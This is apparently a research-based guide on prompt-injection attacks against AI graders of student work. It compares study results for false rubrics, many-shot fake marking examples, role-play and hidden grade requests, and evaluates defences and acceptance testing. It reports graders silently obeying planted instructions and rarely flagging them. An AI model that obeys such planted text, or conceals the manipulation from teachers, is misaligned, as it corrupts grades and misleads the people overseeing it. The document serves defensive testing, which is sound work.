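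Across the leading models, the injections raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. With this many gradings, the effect is statistically significant, but it would rarely change a student's grade. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed in any condition. GPT-5.2 showed small effects in some conditions, with or without reasoning.

Gemini 3 Pro was the exception. On the long professional papers, injections at the beginning or in the middle raised the scores it gave by more than 10 percentage points, while those at the end had no effect. It was vulnerable mainly to the long injection. A school that tested this model only with a sentence at the end of a paper would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

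The injections raised the scores GPT-4o mini gave by nearly 20 percentage points on average, or about two points out of 10. The long injection at the end of the paper worked best on this model, and long injections had up to six times the effect of short ones. On the leading models, the long injection had more than twice the effect of the short one, though both effects were small.

The graders almost never reported the attempt. The leading models mentioned an injection in 1.4% of trials, and Claude, which resisted best, did so in 0.1%. GPT-4o mini never did. The models mentioned short injections more often than long ones (2.3% against 0.6%), perhaps because the long one included an instruction not to. They also mentioned injections more often in the middle of the paper (4.1%) than at the start or end (0.1%). A teacher therefore can't conclude from a normal score and explanation that the student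 didn't include an injection.

Wanjura and colleagues warn that they tried only simple plain-text instructions and that better attacks could be more effective. The many-shot results on Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest they were right, although they tested a different Claude model.

### Chat products in 2025

Some teachers grade by pasting answers into an ordinary chatbot instead of using a purpose-built grader. The hidden-text study *When AI Is Fooled* tested this practice on six products: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot. Testing ended in August 2025, when ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash.

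The experiment used 32 real exam answers to one question from a business course in Hong Kong. The question was worth 12 marks and asked for an analysis of a wellness company's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The injection named the student and asked for a grade of at least 4 (a pass) or at least 9 (the top quarter of the scale). An attack succeeded if the grade reached the requested minimum.

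When the chatbots graded one answer per session, every attack succeeded on every product. Requests for a pass raised grades by an average of 1.4 to 2.3 marks, depending on the product, and requests for a top grade by 3.8 to 5.6. The chatbots tended to give what the student asked for and no more. In one example, Copilot gave a failing answer 3 marks without an injection, 4 when the injection asked for a pass, and 9 when it asked for a top grade. The size of the gain may therefore depend more on the request than on the product.

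A perfect success rate is less certain when the sample is small. The study included about 500 gradings. If six products each graded all 32 answers without attacks in two ways of working, only about ten of the gradings for each product and way of working were of attacked answers. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

The researchers had also refined the injection in earlier trials, where some chatbots gave the wanted grade with comments that didn't support it, and some mentioned that they were granting the student's request. The refined version asked for a matching justification and told the chatbot not to mention the request. Even with these additions, DeepSeek gave one answer 9 out of 12 while calling the analysis "critically underdeveloped". A teacher who read that comment would probably look at the answer again, but a teacher who copied only the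 grades into a spreadsheet would miss the mismatch.

When the chatbots graded the whole class in one session, success rates for top-grade requests fell to between 9% and 63%, and average gains to between 0.4 and 2.0 marks. The researchers argue that carrying text over from one student to the next amplifies the bias, but the attacks they measured worked less well in a shared session. The chatbots also graded more generously in the shared session even without an attack. Four of the six products gave nobody a failing grade, so the researchers couldn't test whether an injection would turn a fail into a pass. The explanations did get worse, and sometimes repeated from one student to the next.

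### A small grader and other kinds of work

*SteadyEval* (Anghel, Craciun and colleagues, 2026, in *Computers*) used attacks closer to short-answer grading, but the grader was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The study used 428 answers from two university exams in Romania, one in machine learning and one in computer networking. Each answer got a score from 1 to 10. The grader ran at temperature 0, so random variation should have been small.

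Without any defence, attacks raised scores by an average of 1.23 points. The average rise was 1.95 points in networking but only 0.57 in machine learning, where more than a quarter of the score changes were drops of about two points or more. The next table gives the results by type of attack, where an attack counts as successful only if it raised the score by at least two points.

| Attack | Average rise, out of 10 | Success rate |
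|---|---|---|
| False rubric | 2.15 | 53.9% |
| Instruction hidden in a web-page comment | 1.31 | 44.2% |
| Direct demand for full marks | 1.15 | 41.5% |
| Role-play as a supportive friend | 0.34 | 33.2% |

The role-play instruction raised a third of the scores by two points or more but raised the average by only a third of a point, so it must have lowered many other scores. This looks more like scores changing whenever text is added than like the grader following the instruction. Anghel and colleagues didn't test the effect of adding a harmless sentence, which would show how much of the other results has the same cause.

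The set-up was also unrealistic because three of the four attacks came between tags that labelled them as a student attack, and real students wouldn't add such tags. The label could have warned the grader or made the instruction stand out.

This grader was too inaccurate to use even on clean answers, where its scores differed from the human markers' average by 2.67 points out of 10. Under attack, the error fell to 2.14 because the grader had been too harsh and the attacks raised its scores. A school that monitored only accuracy would have concluded that the grader had improved.

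In programming assignments, role-play was the most effective attack rather than the least effective. *How to Trick Your AI TA* tested it on six models with submissions that contained incorrect solutions. Role-play succeeded on about 88% of submissions on average, ranging from 58% on the small open model Gemma-3 to 97.5% on GPT-4.1 Mini. It raised marks by about 51 points out of 100 on average. The next best technique, which disguised the request for full marks as something innocent, raised them by about 19. Some attacks backfired, such as false claims about the evidence (for example, that the program had passed all its tests), which lowered the marks Llama-3.2 gave by about 24 points.

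The success rates in that study count any mark more than 15% above what the rubric justified. They don't compare the mark with the same grader's mark for the clean submission, so a grader that was already too generous would also produce "successes". The 51-point rise has the same weakness, because the formula subtracts the mark the rubric justified, not the mark for the clean submission. But ordinary generosity can't easily explain why role-play did so much better than the other techniques on the same graders.

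In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) graded about 1,500 trial essays from Estonia with models from OpenAI and Google, and they identify injection as one of the risks of such a system. Their program sent each essay to the model nine times, once for each criterion worth 0 to 3 points, so an injected instruction would have to work all nine times to earn the full 27 points. The program put the essay at the end of the prompt, the position that favoured the attacker in GradingAttack. Human markers gave the younger students' essays an average of 16 points, so a completely successful attack on an average one would add about 11.

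### Why the results differ

Different studies define success as any rise in score, a rise of at least two points, reaching a requested grade, or exceeding the deserved mark by a margin. Their success rates are not comparable, so the next table gives the average rise instead.

| Grader | Attack | Average rise, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hand-written instructions | −2% |
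| Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 together | Short and long injections | 3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Four kinds of instruction | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | Short and long injections | Nearly 20% |
| GPT-5 mini | Hand-written instructions | 23% |
| Six chat products, one answer at a time | Hidden request for a top grade | 32% to 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Hand-written instructions | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hand-written instructions | 61% |

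Differences in how the two main studies define success explain little of the gap between their results. On the same measure, hand-written instructions raised GPT-5 mini's scores about nine times as much as Wanjura and colleagues' injections raised those of the leading models. But the table also shows some agreement between the studies. Simple instructions had almost no effect on either Claude model and similar effects on GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, the two small OpenAI models.

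**Model size and age.** Wanjura and colleagues gave all their models the same papers and injections, so the difference between GPT-4o mini and the others must come from the models. GPT-4o mini is both smaller and older, so either size or age could explain the difference. The results from the Michigan State study suggest size, because GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash both did badly, and they are recent models but the cheaper versions in their families. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study tested GPT-5 mini beside GPT-5.2, or Gemini 3 Flash beside Gemini 3 Pro.

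Model size can't be the only cause. Qwen3-4B resisted hand-written instructions better than two commercial models. In the code-grading study, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 had the lowest average attack success rate of the six graders, at 24%. How each company trains its models probably matters too. The Michigan State researchers suggest that commercial developers train their models against known injections, which would explain why Claude ignored commands but followed false examples. They didn't test this either, and it would be hard for outsiders to test.

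The type of attack is a better-supported explanation, because the Michigan State study tried different attacks on the same grader. Attacks on Claude succeeded 5% of the time with hand-written instructions and 47% of the time with the many-shot attack. Wanjura and colleagues didn't try anything like the many-shot attack, so a school can't take their report as evidence that a grader would resist it. But the type of attack doesn't explain the results on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, where instructions of one or two sentences worked. The Wharton report's short injection was similar to those instructions, and its long one was more forceful.

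The wording of an attack can matter even on a single model. When GradingAttack tried role-play on Llama-3.1-8B, it worked on only 5% of science answers, while hand-written instructions raised every score the same model gave in the Michigan State study. The two studies also used different scales. GradingAttack's grader marked answers right or wrong, so an attack had to reverse the verdict, while the Michigan State study used a 0-to-3 scale, where a small rise counted. But the average gain on that scale was at least 0.40 of its range in every subject, so small rises can't account for most of the difference.

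**Length of the answer.** The evidence doesn't show that an instruction has less effect in a longer answer, although 20 words make up half of a short answer and only a tiny part of a research paper. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable on the long professional papers than on the student papers. In the Michigan State study, hand-written instructions worked better on essays than on short answers when the grader was GPT-5 mini, but Qwen3-4B was most vulnerable on the artificial intelligence questions. Subject and length changed together in both studies, so neither isolates the effect of length. A tester could isolate it by attacking the same answer with and without a few extra paragraphs of ordinary text.

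Wanjura and colleagues tested instructions in different places and found that the most effective position depended on the model. The Michigan State researchers always put hand-written instructions at the end of the answer, the position where Gemini 3 Pro resisted and Gemini 3 Flash didn't. This makes the two sets of results harder to reconcile, unless instructions at the end of a long paper affect a model differently from instructions at the end of a short answer in the middle of a template. Nobody has compared these two positions on the same grader.

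The Wharton graders judged general qualities such as clarity and depth, whereas a short-answer grader checks for particular facts against a reference answer. An instruction might interfere more with one task than with the other, but none of these studies varied the task while keeping the model and the attack the same.

A fairly small experiment could settle much of this disagreement. It would give GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 the same few hundred short answers, with the same hand-written instructions and 32 false examples, then repeat the test with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. If the larger model in each pair resisted the instructions, size or the training that goes with it would explain most of the disagreement. If the instructions worked on both models in a pair, the short-answer task would be the likelier cause.

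### Newer models

The newest grader tested in these studies is Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026. If a school uses the latest version of a commercial model, its grader is one that none of these studies attacked.

Older results do not reliably predict how newer models will behave. Simple instructions raised the scores that GPT-5 mini gave about as much as those from GPT-4o mini, which is a generation older, though the two models faced different tests. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave students the grades they requested, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, was the most vulnerable of the commercial models in the Michigan State study. Two Claude models resisted simple instructions, but they were released within months of each other.

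## Choosing and testing defences

A school can clean or shorten the student's answer, mark where it begins and ends in the grading prompt, screen it with another model, combine several graders, or grade with a model trained to ignore instructions in data. Each defence fails against different attacks, so a tester should measure them separately before combining them.

### Cleaning and shortening the answer

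Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, describe a grader for programming notebooks that they used in a machine-learning course with 24 students. Before grading, their software converts unusual characters to standard ones, deletes invisible control characters and puts markers around the student's text. If a student has typed a copy of a marker, the software replaces its characters with harmless ones, so the student can't end the answer early and continue in the teacher's part of the prompt. After grading, the software accepts the model's reply only if it follows a fixed format, and forces the score into the valid range. The checks after grading prevent an impossible score such as 30 out of 3, but not an undeserved 3 out of 3.

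To test the system, Hajizada and colleagues added six kinds of attack to weak answers to three questions. None raised the score that GPT-4.1 gave. With GPT-4.1 mini, all six raised the score on one question, by an average of one point out of 10, and none raised it on the other two. The six attacks had little in common, so they may not have caused the rise. That answer was graded only once without an attack, and its score may have been a point too low. The researchers also didn't run the attacks with the defences switched off, so GPT-4.1 might have resisted them without the defences.

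A length limit is even simpler, and it rules out the many-shot attack, which the other defences handle worst. In the exam data that Anghel and colleagues used to train a filter, 95% of the cleaned answers had 59 words or fewer. A limit of 100 words would have affected very few honest students and left room for at most one false example. The software should also limit characters, because a student can leave out the spaces between words.

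A length limit won't stop an instruction written into an answer. In the same data, the attacks lengthened the median answer only from 35 words to between 46 and 62.

### Boundaries and warnings in the prompt

A preventive instruction is text in the grading prompt that tells the grader to ignore instructions in the answer. The Michigan State researchers wrote three and also tried them together:

- A boundary, placed before the answer, tells the grader that everything between two markers is untrusted and that it should follow only what lies outside them.
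- A content check, placed straight after the answer, lists common tricks such as false rubrics and new roles, and tells the grader to disregard them silently.
- A final constraint, placed after the rubric, says which rubric is valid, limits the reply to the permitted scores, and gives the lowest score to an answer that is empty or contains only an attack.

A grader that follows the word "silently" in its instructions won't mention the manipulation attempt in its explanation, so the teacher won't find out about it.

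The boundary instruction reduced the attention Qwen3-4B gave to a hand-written injection by 54.5%, the content check by about 28% and the final constraint by about 32%. The final constraint received the most attention of the three instructions, even though it reduced attention to the injection less than the boundary did.

Any added sentence takes some attention from the rest, but that can't explain most of the drop here. The boundary received about 7% of the attention, so if the other sentences had shared the loss in proportion, each would have lost about 7% of its attention, not half.

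The researchers think the boundary works better because it comes first, since the tokens of an injection can attend to a warning before them but not to one after them. This is plausible, but the three instructions differ in wording as well as position. A tester could separate the two effects by comparing runs with the same sentence placed before and after the answer. The comparison should include scores, because the attention result comes from one small model and doesn't show how many students would have gained marks.

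Even a well-placed boundary may fail, because it is only text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion (2026)* examined the internal activity of four models and found that they identified the source of a passage by its style rather than by the tags around it. A student who writes in the style of a teacher's marking instructions may therefore get past a boundary that would stop a clumsier attempt.

### Guard models

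A guard model is a separate model that screens text. An input guard checks the student's answer before it reaches the grader, and an output guard checks the grader's reply. The Michigan State researchers tried several guards, including PIGuard, which specialises in detecting prompt injection, and OSS-Guard, which follows a written policy that the school can change. The table gives each guard's recall, the share of attacks it caught.

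| Guard model | Hand-written instructions | Strings written by a model (PAIR) | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 93.9% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Guard | 95.8% | 6.5% | 3.3% |

A school that tested only hand-written instructions would have preferred OSS-Guard. Accuracy is also a poor guide. OSS-Guard classified 69.8% of the texts in the many-shot test correctly while missing nearly every attack, because about two-thirds of the texts were honest answers and it let almost all of them through. Llama Guard, which screens for harmful content, caught no attacks in almost every test.

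PIGuard's detection rate also varied widely between subjects, which its averages don't show. It caught every hand-written attack on the short answers but only about three-quarters of those on the essays. It caught only about half of the many-shot attacks in earth science.

The researchers tested OSS-Guard with two versions of its policy, labelled active and passive, and the wording greatly affected how many attacks it caught. On the earth science answers prepared for GPT-5 mini, OSS-Guard caught 91% of hand-written attacks with the active policy and 11% with the passive one. Against the PAIR strings, it caught 0.5% with the active policy and 30% with the passive one. A school that edits its policy should run the whole test again.

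An output guard checks the grader's explanation for signs that it followed an injected instruction, such as a remark that it is using an updated rubric. But the guard can catch only what the grader writes down, and the models that Wanjura and colleagues tested almost never mentioned an injection.

### Instructions and guard models compared

The next table compares the two kinds of defence in the Michigan State study with the undefended results. Each cell gives the share of attacked answers whose scores rose with no defence, then with preventive instructions, then with PIGuard, averaged over the four subjects.

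| Grader | Hand-written | PAIR | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77%, 54%, 6% | 28%, 41%, 3% | 65%, 73%, 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88%, 56%, 22% | 49%, 18%, 17% | 60%, 56%, 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5%, 3%, 1% | 2%, 4%, 1% | 47%, 40%, 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60%, 23%, 4% | 44%, 26%, 6% | 85%, 84%, 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100%, 95%, 7% | 62%, 20%, 11% | 81%, 73%, 18% |

Preventive instructions reduced the average success of hand-written attacks from 66% to 46%. They helped Qwen3-4B most and Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all. Against the many-shot attack, they reduced average success only from 68% to 65%. On GPT-5 mini, both the many-shot attack and the PAIR strings succeeded more often with the instructions than without them. Chance may explain part of the increase, but a school using this grader has no reason to think the instructions would protect it from false marking examples.

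However, the instructions changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1% on average, so a school loses little by including them.

The comparison favours PIGuard, which looks far better partly because the researchers didn't grade the flagged answers again. They assumed each would get the score it would have had without the attack, which requires removing the attack perfectly. Under this assumption, an attack can succeed only if PIGuard misses it. On GPT-5 mini, the 6% success rate for hand-written attacks comes almost entirely from the quarter of attacked essays that PIGuard missed. On short answers alone, the rate would be close to zero.

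Gemini's 22% doesn't fit this account. PIGuard missed only about 6% of the hand-written attacks in the Gemini test, and an answer that returns to its clean score hasn't gained any marks. The clean scores may have come from a different run, in which case random increases would count as successful attacks, or the two results may cover different answers. Either way, the 22% probably understates how well PIGuard protected Gemini.

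### How many honest students a guard model flags

The comparison also ignores the honest students whom a guard model flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an attack. PIGuard's precision on hand-written attacks was 0.996, but about half of the texts in that test were attacks. Attacks will be a smaller share of the answers in a real class, so precision would probably be lower.

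The false alarm rate, which is the share of honest answers flagged, doesn't depend on how common attacks are. With recall $R$ and precision $P$, it is

$$\text{false alarm rate} = R \times \frac{1-P}{P} \times \frac{\text{attacks in the test}}{\text{honest answers in the test}}.$$

For PIGuard, this gives $0.939 \times 0.004/0.996 \times 1$, or about 0.4%.

Suppose a school grades 10,000 answers and 100 of them contain hand-written attacks. PIGuard would catch about 94 of the attacks, but it would also flag about 0.38% of the 9,900 honest answers, or 37. So 28% of the flagged answers would be honest, compared with the 0.4% implied by the published precision. This share rises as attacks become rarer.

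| Attacks among 10,000 answers | Attacks caught | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 939 | 34 | 97% |
| 100 | 94 | 37 | 72% |
| 10 | 9 | 38 | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 38 | 0% |

A flag is therefore a reason for a person to read the answer, but it doesn't prove cheating. If the software gave every flagged answer a zero, 38 honest answers would fail even in a school where nobody cheated.

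The 0.4% false-alarm rate is an average, and the rate varied between subjects. In the hand-written tests, PIGuard flagged almost no honest chemistry answers, but it flagged between 0.4% and 1.4% of honest answers about artificial intelligence, depending on the test. At 1.4%, the school in the example would flag about 140 honest students to catch 100 attacks. PIGuard reads only the answer, so the choice of grader can't explain that range. The tests must have used somewhat different sets of answers, and a few extra false alarms were enough to triple the rate.

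A school should measure the false-alarm rate on its own students' past answers. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ honest answers is $(1-f)^n$. For a rate of 0.4% and 750 answers, that is about 5%. So if the guard flags none of 750 honest answers, the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.4%. Fifty answers without a flag would be too few to support that conclusion.

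The sample should include honest answers that resemble instructions. A student explaining how to collect the water from the iced glass may write "wipe the glass" and "weigh the cloth", and the answer to a computing question may be a command.

### Removing the attack and then grading

Software can try to delete the attack from an answer and grade what remains, instead of flagging the answer. Anghel and colleagues built such a filter by training Mistral-7B-Instruct further on 2,250 examples, each pairing a clean or attacked answer with the cleaned text the filter should produce. The same Mistral model, without the extra training, then graded the filter's output.

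With the filter, attacks lowered scores by an average of 0.05 points out of 10, instead of raising them by 1.23. But many individual scores still changed. The share of false rubrics that raised a score by at least two points fell from 54% to 27%, while the share for direct demands fell only from 42% to 36%, and the share for role-play rose from 33% to 35%. The average is close to zero because other scores fell by similar amounts. Students who attack this grader therefore risk losing marks, but some would still gain them.

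These results may also overstate how well the filter works. The researchers trained it on answers from the same two exams and on the same four kinds of attack that they used to test it. Three of the four kinds also had a label that marked them as attacks, and the filter could have learned to delete whatever came after that label.

The filter changed honest answers too. The average error on clean answers fell from 2.81 to 2.25 points on the machine-learning exam but rose from 2.59 to 3.27 on the networking exam. Anghel and colleagues explain that networking answers are often terse and earn marks for exact protocol names, abbreviations and fragments of commands, so a small deletion can remove the words that earn those marks. They also warn that a filter might delete legitimate text by students who are not native speakers or who write informally.

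In networking, the filtered grader's scores were 2.21 points below the average of a panel of two human markers and the unfiltered grader. The filter probably caused only a small part of this gap, because it changed clean networking scores by 0.62 of a point on average. The grader must have been much stricter than the human markers even without the filter. A school can check whether the filter or the grader causes the strictness by comparing the filtered and unfiltered scores with a teacher's marks. If the filter is the cause, the researchers suggest running it only on answers that look like attacks, or correcting the scores for each course.

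### Using a panel of graders

An attack that fools one model may not fool another, so a school could give each answer to three graders and take the middle score. Whether this helps depends on which graders it chooses.

Suppose GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would all give the leaking-glass answer 1 out of 3. The middle score rises if an attack works on at least two of them. If the attack works on each grader independently, with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the chance of this is

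$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3.$$

With the undefended rates for hand-written instructions (0.77, 0.88 and 0.05), the result is about 0.69. The panel does better than GPT-5 mini or Gemini alone but far worse than Claude alone, because the two weak graders outvote the strong one. For the many-shot attack, the same formula gives about 0.61, again worse than Claude's 0.47. Real panels could do even worse, because an attacked answer that fools one model may be more likely to fool another.

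A panel is more useful as an alarm. If an answer containing a hand-written instruction gets 3 from two graders and 1 from Claude, the disagreement is a reason for the school to check the answer. But graders also disagree about honest work, especially when it is partly correct. In Anghel and colleagues' study, the filtered grader differed from the panel by an average of 2.38 points out of 10 on clean answers, so an alarm set at two points would have gone off often. The tester should record how far the graders disagree on clean answers before choosing a threshold.

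Input filters and guard models can also screen answers before a panel grades them. But if all the graders share one filter, its mistakes affect every grader. For example, a phrase it wrongly deletes is missing from every grader's copy.

### Models trained to separate instructions from data

The defences so far leave the grading model unchanged. A developer can also train the model itself to treat one part of its input as data. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, did this by showing a model pairs of replies. Each training input $x$ contains a legitimate instruction and some data with another instruction planted in it. The good reply $y_w$ carries out the legitimate instruction, and the bad reply $y_l$ obeys the planted one. Training lowers the loss

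$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gave to it, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the good reply becomes more probable and the bad one less probable. In a grading example, $y_w$ would be the score of 1 that the leaking-glass answer deserves, and $y_l$ would be the score of 3 that the student asked for. Earlier methods trained only on good replies, so the model never learned what to avoid.

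In the first version, the researchers always planted the false instruction at the end of the data, so larger models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even a legitimate one. A grader trained this way might ignore a teacher's final reminder about the rubric. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) corrected this by planting about half of the instructions at the beginning. It also used example replies written by the original model, so that training wouldn't change the model's style unnecessarily.

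They trained both open models that the Michigan State researchers used as graders. In two general tests on Qwen3-4B, the training cut the success rate of planted instructions from 100% to 1.0% and from 97.3% to 5.8%, and it barely changed the model's score on a broad knowledge test. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of optimised GCG suffixes from 87.0% to 20.7%. After the same training, 47.1% of such suffixes still worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They say that strong attacks adapted to the defence still work.

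None of these tests involved grades or long series of false marking examples. A many-shot attack contains no planted instruction for the model to ignore, so this training may not help against it. But the training may help with honest answers that contain commands. When Chen and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter model to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it succeeded 19.8% of the time before training and 78.9% after.

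The training helps only if the school's software sends the student's answer in the separate data slot that the model was trained to treat as untrusted. If the software pastes the answer into the teacher's message, as the Michigan State template does, the model cannot identify it as the student's.

Commercial developers use related training, but schools can't inspect it. In one of the general tests, planted instructions worked 52.6% of the time on GPT-5 and 74.6% on Gemini 3 Pro, even though the data arrived as the output of a software tool, where these models are supposed to be less likely to follow instructions. Planted instructions worked much less often when the same models were using tools to carry out tasks for a user. A school with a commercial grader could try sending answers as tool output and compare the results with those from its ordinary template.

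### Testing against someone who knows the defence

A short-answer grader with a 100-word limit and PIGuard would have stopped nearly all the attacks in the Michigan State study. The many-shot attack would have exceeded the word limit, and PIGuard caught every hand-written instruction on short answers. PIGuard missed 6% to 13% of the PAIR strings, depending on the subject, but those strings raised fewer than a third of GPT-5 mini's scores, so about 2% to 4% of PAIR attacks on that model would have succeeded.

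But the attackers in that study didn't know about the defences. A student who gets a score back after every assignment will notice that an attack has stopped working and try another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models (2026)* came to a similar conclusion about defences that rely on the model to protect itself. The only defence that worked was checking the output with ordinary program code. But that test concerned secrets, and although a program can search a reply for a secret it already knows, it can't tell whether a score of 3 is deserved. Length limits and character cleaning are the nearest equivalent for a grader, because they work the same way however persuasive the text is.

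A tester should therefore finalise the defences first, then have someone who knows what they are try to get past them. This person could see the wording of the preventive instructions, the length limit and which attempts the guard model flagged, and could revise the attacks over several rounds. The tester should report these results separately from those for the original attacks. If an afternoon's work raises the success rate from 3% to 40%, the 3% applies only to students who make little effort to get past the defences.

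Each round should also include the clean answers. A school that responds to every new attack with another warning or a stricter filter may end up with a grader that is hard to fool but marks honest students down, and tests that contain only attacks won't reveal this.

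## Deciding whether and how to use the grader

Whether and how to use a grader depends on how much harm a wrong grade would do and whether anyone would notice. If a grader gives undeserved marks to 3% of attacked answers, a teacher might still use it for practice quizzes, but an examination board shouldn't use its grades alone to decide who gets into university. For some assessments, the law or an examination authority's rules already determine part of the choice.

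### What the grade is for

Students who manipulate a practice quiz mostly harm their own learning. If the leaking-glass answer gets 3 out of 3, the student who wrote it misses an explanation of condensation, and the teacher may move on too early. The next test that a person marks will probably reveal the gap. If the quiz scores don't count towards anything, a school can use the grader without having a person check them. But students can also use the quiz to practise manipulating the grader, so a school that uses the same grader for marks that count should assume that they have.

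Coursework marks do count, and students have days to try ways of manipulating the grader. Schools usually have a teacher who knows the student and can read the work, but that teacher now has less evidence to judge by. The *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) from Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, warns that it is increasingly difficult to establish whether unsupervised work, especially extended writing, is entirely the student's own. Good coursework is therefore weak evidence that a student's surprisingly high score elsewhere is genuine.

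In an examination, the student has one attempt under supervision, and a student who writes by hand is unlikely to copy out 32 false marking examples. But the marker doesn't know the student, and a wrong grade can be hard to undo once a college has filled its places. The safest way to use a grader here is to check human marks. If a person gives the leaking-glass answer 1 and the manipulated grader gives it 3, the difference draws attention to the answer.

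The school has to make that comparison for each answer. Two people mark each essay in Estonia's national exam for school-leavers, and a third reads it if their scores differ by more than 30%. According to Karjus and colleagues, this happened to 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. If a school applied the same rule to the total of a 60-mark paper of short answers, a two-mark gain on one answer would make a difference of only about 3%, which is too small to trigger a third reading.

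### Rules that limit the choice

In England, an examination board can't use a language model as the only marker for a regulated qualification. Ofqual (2024) told the boards this in September 2023 because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions. It also cited possible bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency. It didn't mention students manipulating the marker, but the rule limits the damage they could do. Ofqual (2026) repeated the position in January, and BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* quotes its July statement that the regulatory approach "remains the same".

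Ofqual's 2024 policy doesn't count computer marking as AI if human experts have fixed the marking rules and the system can't adapt them. A simple keyword counter, like the one the Edgenuity students fooled, would probably fall outside the ban, even though it is easier to fool than many language models.

The rule for work that schools mark themselves is more specific. *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), published by JCQ, the body that represents the main UK examination boards, lets teachers use AI tools to help with marking. However, a person must review every piece of work in full, not just a sample, and decide the mark, whatever the tool produces. NCFE, an awarding body for vocational qualifications, also requires assessors to review each submission, and requires schools to give them guidance on what to do when they disagree with the AI.

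Some teachers think even this goes too far. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, called the permission preposterous in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. The article presents the permission as new, but it was already in JCQ's April 2025 document. Van Reyk said there was no evidence that general chatbots could mark fairly, and that teachers had no training in using them to mark. JCQ replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking. A school could answer Van Reyk's first objection for its own grader by testing it.

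The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Karjus and colleagues take this to mean that a national exam can't rely on fully automated grading without meaningful human control. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make a model err. A false rubric in an answer box seems to be such an input. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so the developer has to decide what rate is appropriate and be able to defend it.

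These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education. A school that buys a grader before then could still ask the seller for the results of its attack tests.

### The acceptance test

Before testing the grader, the school should write down what would count as a pass, so that the results don't influence the standard. For coursework, it might require that the grader agree with teachers about as well as teachers agree with each other, that attacks raise the scores of fewer than 1% of wrong answers by a full point, and that the guard model flag fewer than 0.5% of honest answers. The school can choose different figures.

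1. **Freeze the grader.** Record the exact model version, settings, grading prompt, rubrics and any code that cleans answers or extracts scores. Some developers offer both a dated version of a model and a name that always refers to the newest one. Use the dated version.
2. **Grade clean answers repeatedly.** Take answers that a teacher has marked, from every type of question the school plans to use, and grade them in two separate rounds of five runs, one for the baseline and one to measure chance rises. Stop here if the grader is too inaccurate or erratic.
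3. **Attack it.** Put each family of attack in the answer field, along with harmless text of the same length. Submit the answers with no content too. If the model's weights are public, include optimised suffixes.
4. **Add the defences and repeat everything**, including the clean answers.
5. **Let someone who knows the defences try to beat them**, then run the best new attacks on answers that this person hasn't used.
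6. **Test again after any change** to the model, prompt, rubric, guard model or cleaning code.

The second step can rule out a model before any attack. Hajizada and colleagues graded 23 students' notebooks five times with each of four OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 gave 15 of the students the same total every time, and no total varied by more than one point. GPT-5 gave only three students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points. They ran GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, but the version of GPT-5 they used didn't allow a temperature below 1. A school that wants to use a model with varying scores could average several runs, but it would need to check that the averages are stable enough.

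The computing for a test costs little. Suppose a school tests a grader on 300 answers under eight conditions: the baseline, the second clean round, the harmless text and five families of attack. With five runs each, that is 12,000 gradings, or 24,000 after repeating them with the defences. Hajizada and colleagues paid about 10 cents to grade a 26-question notebook once with GPT-4.1, or about 0.4 cents a question. At that price, the whole test would cost about $100. The school would probably spend more on staff time to mark the 300 answers by hand and write the attacks.

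To monitor the grader, the school can have it score the same set of perhaps 50 clean and attacked answers every week. If the scores change more than they usually do, the school should run the full test, even if the developer hasn't announced an update.

If a grader fails the tests, a school may still be able to use it for something less important, such as practice quizzes. The school could also replace the model and start again from the first step.

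### How many trials are enough

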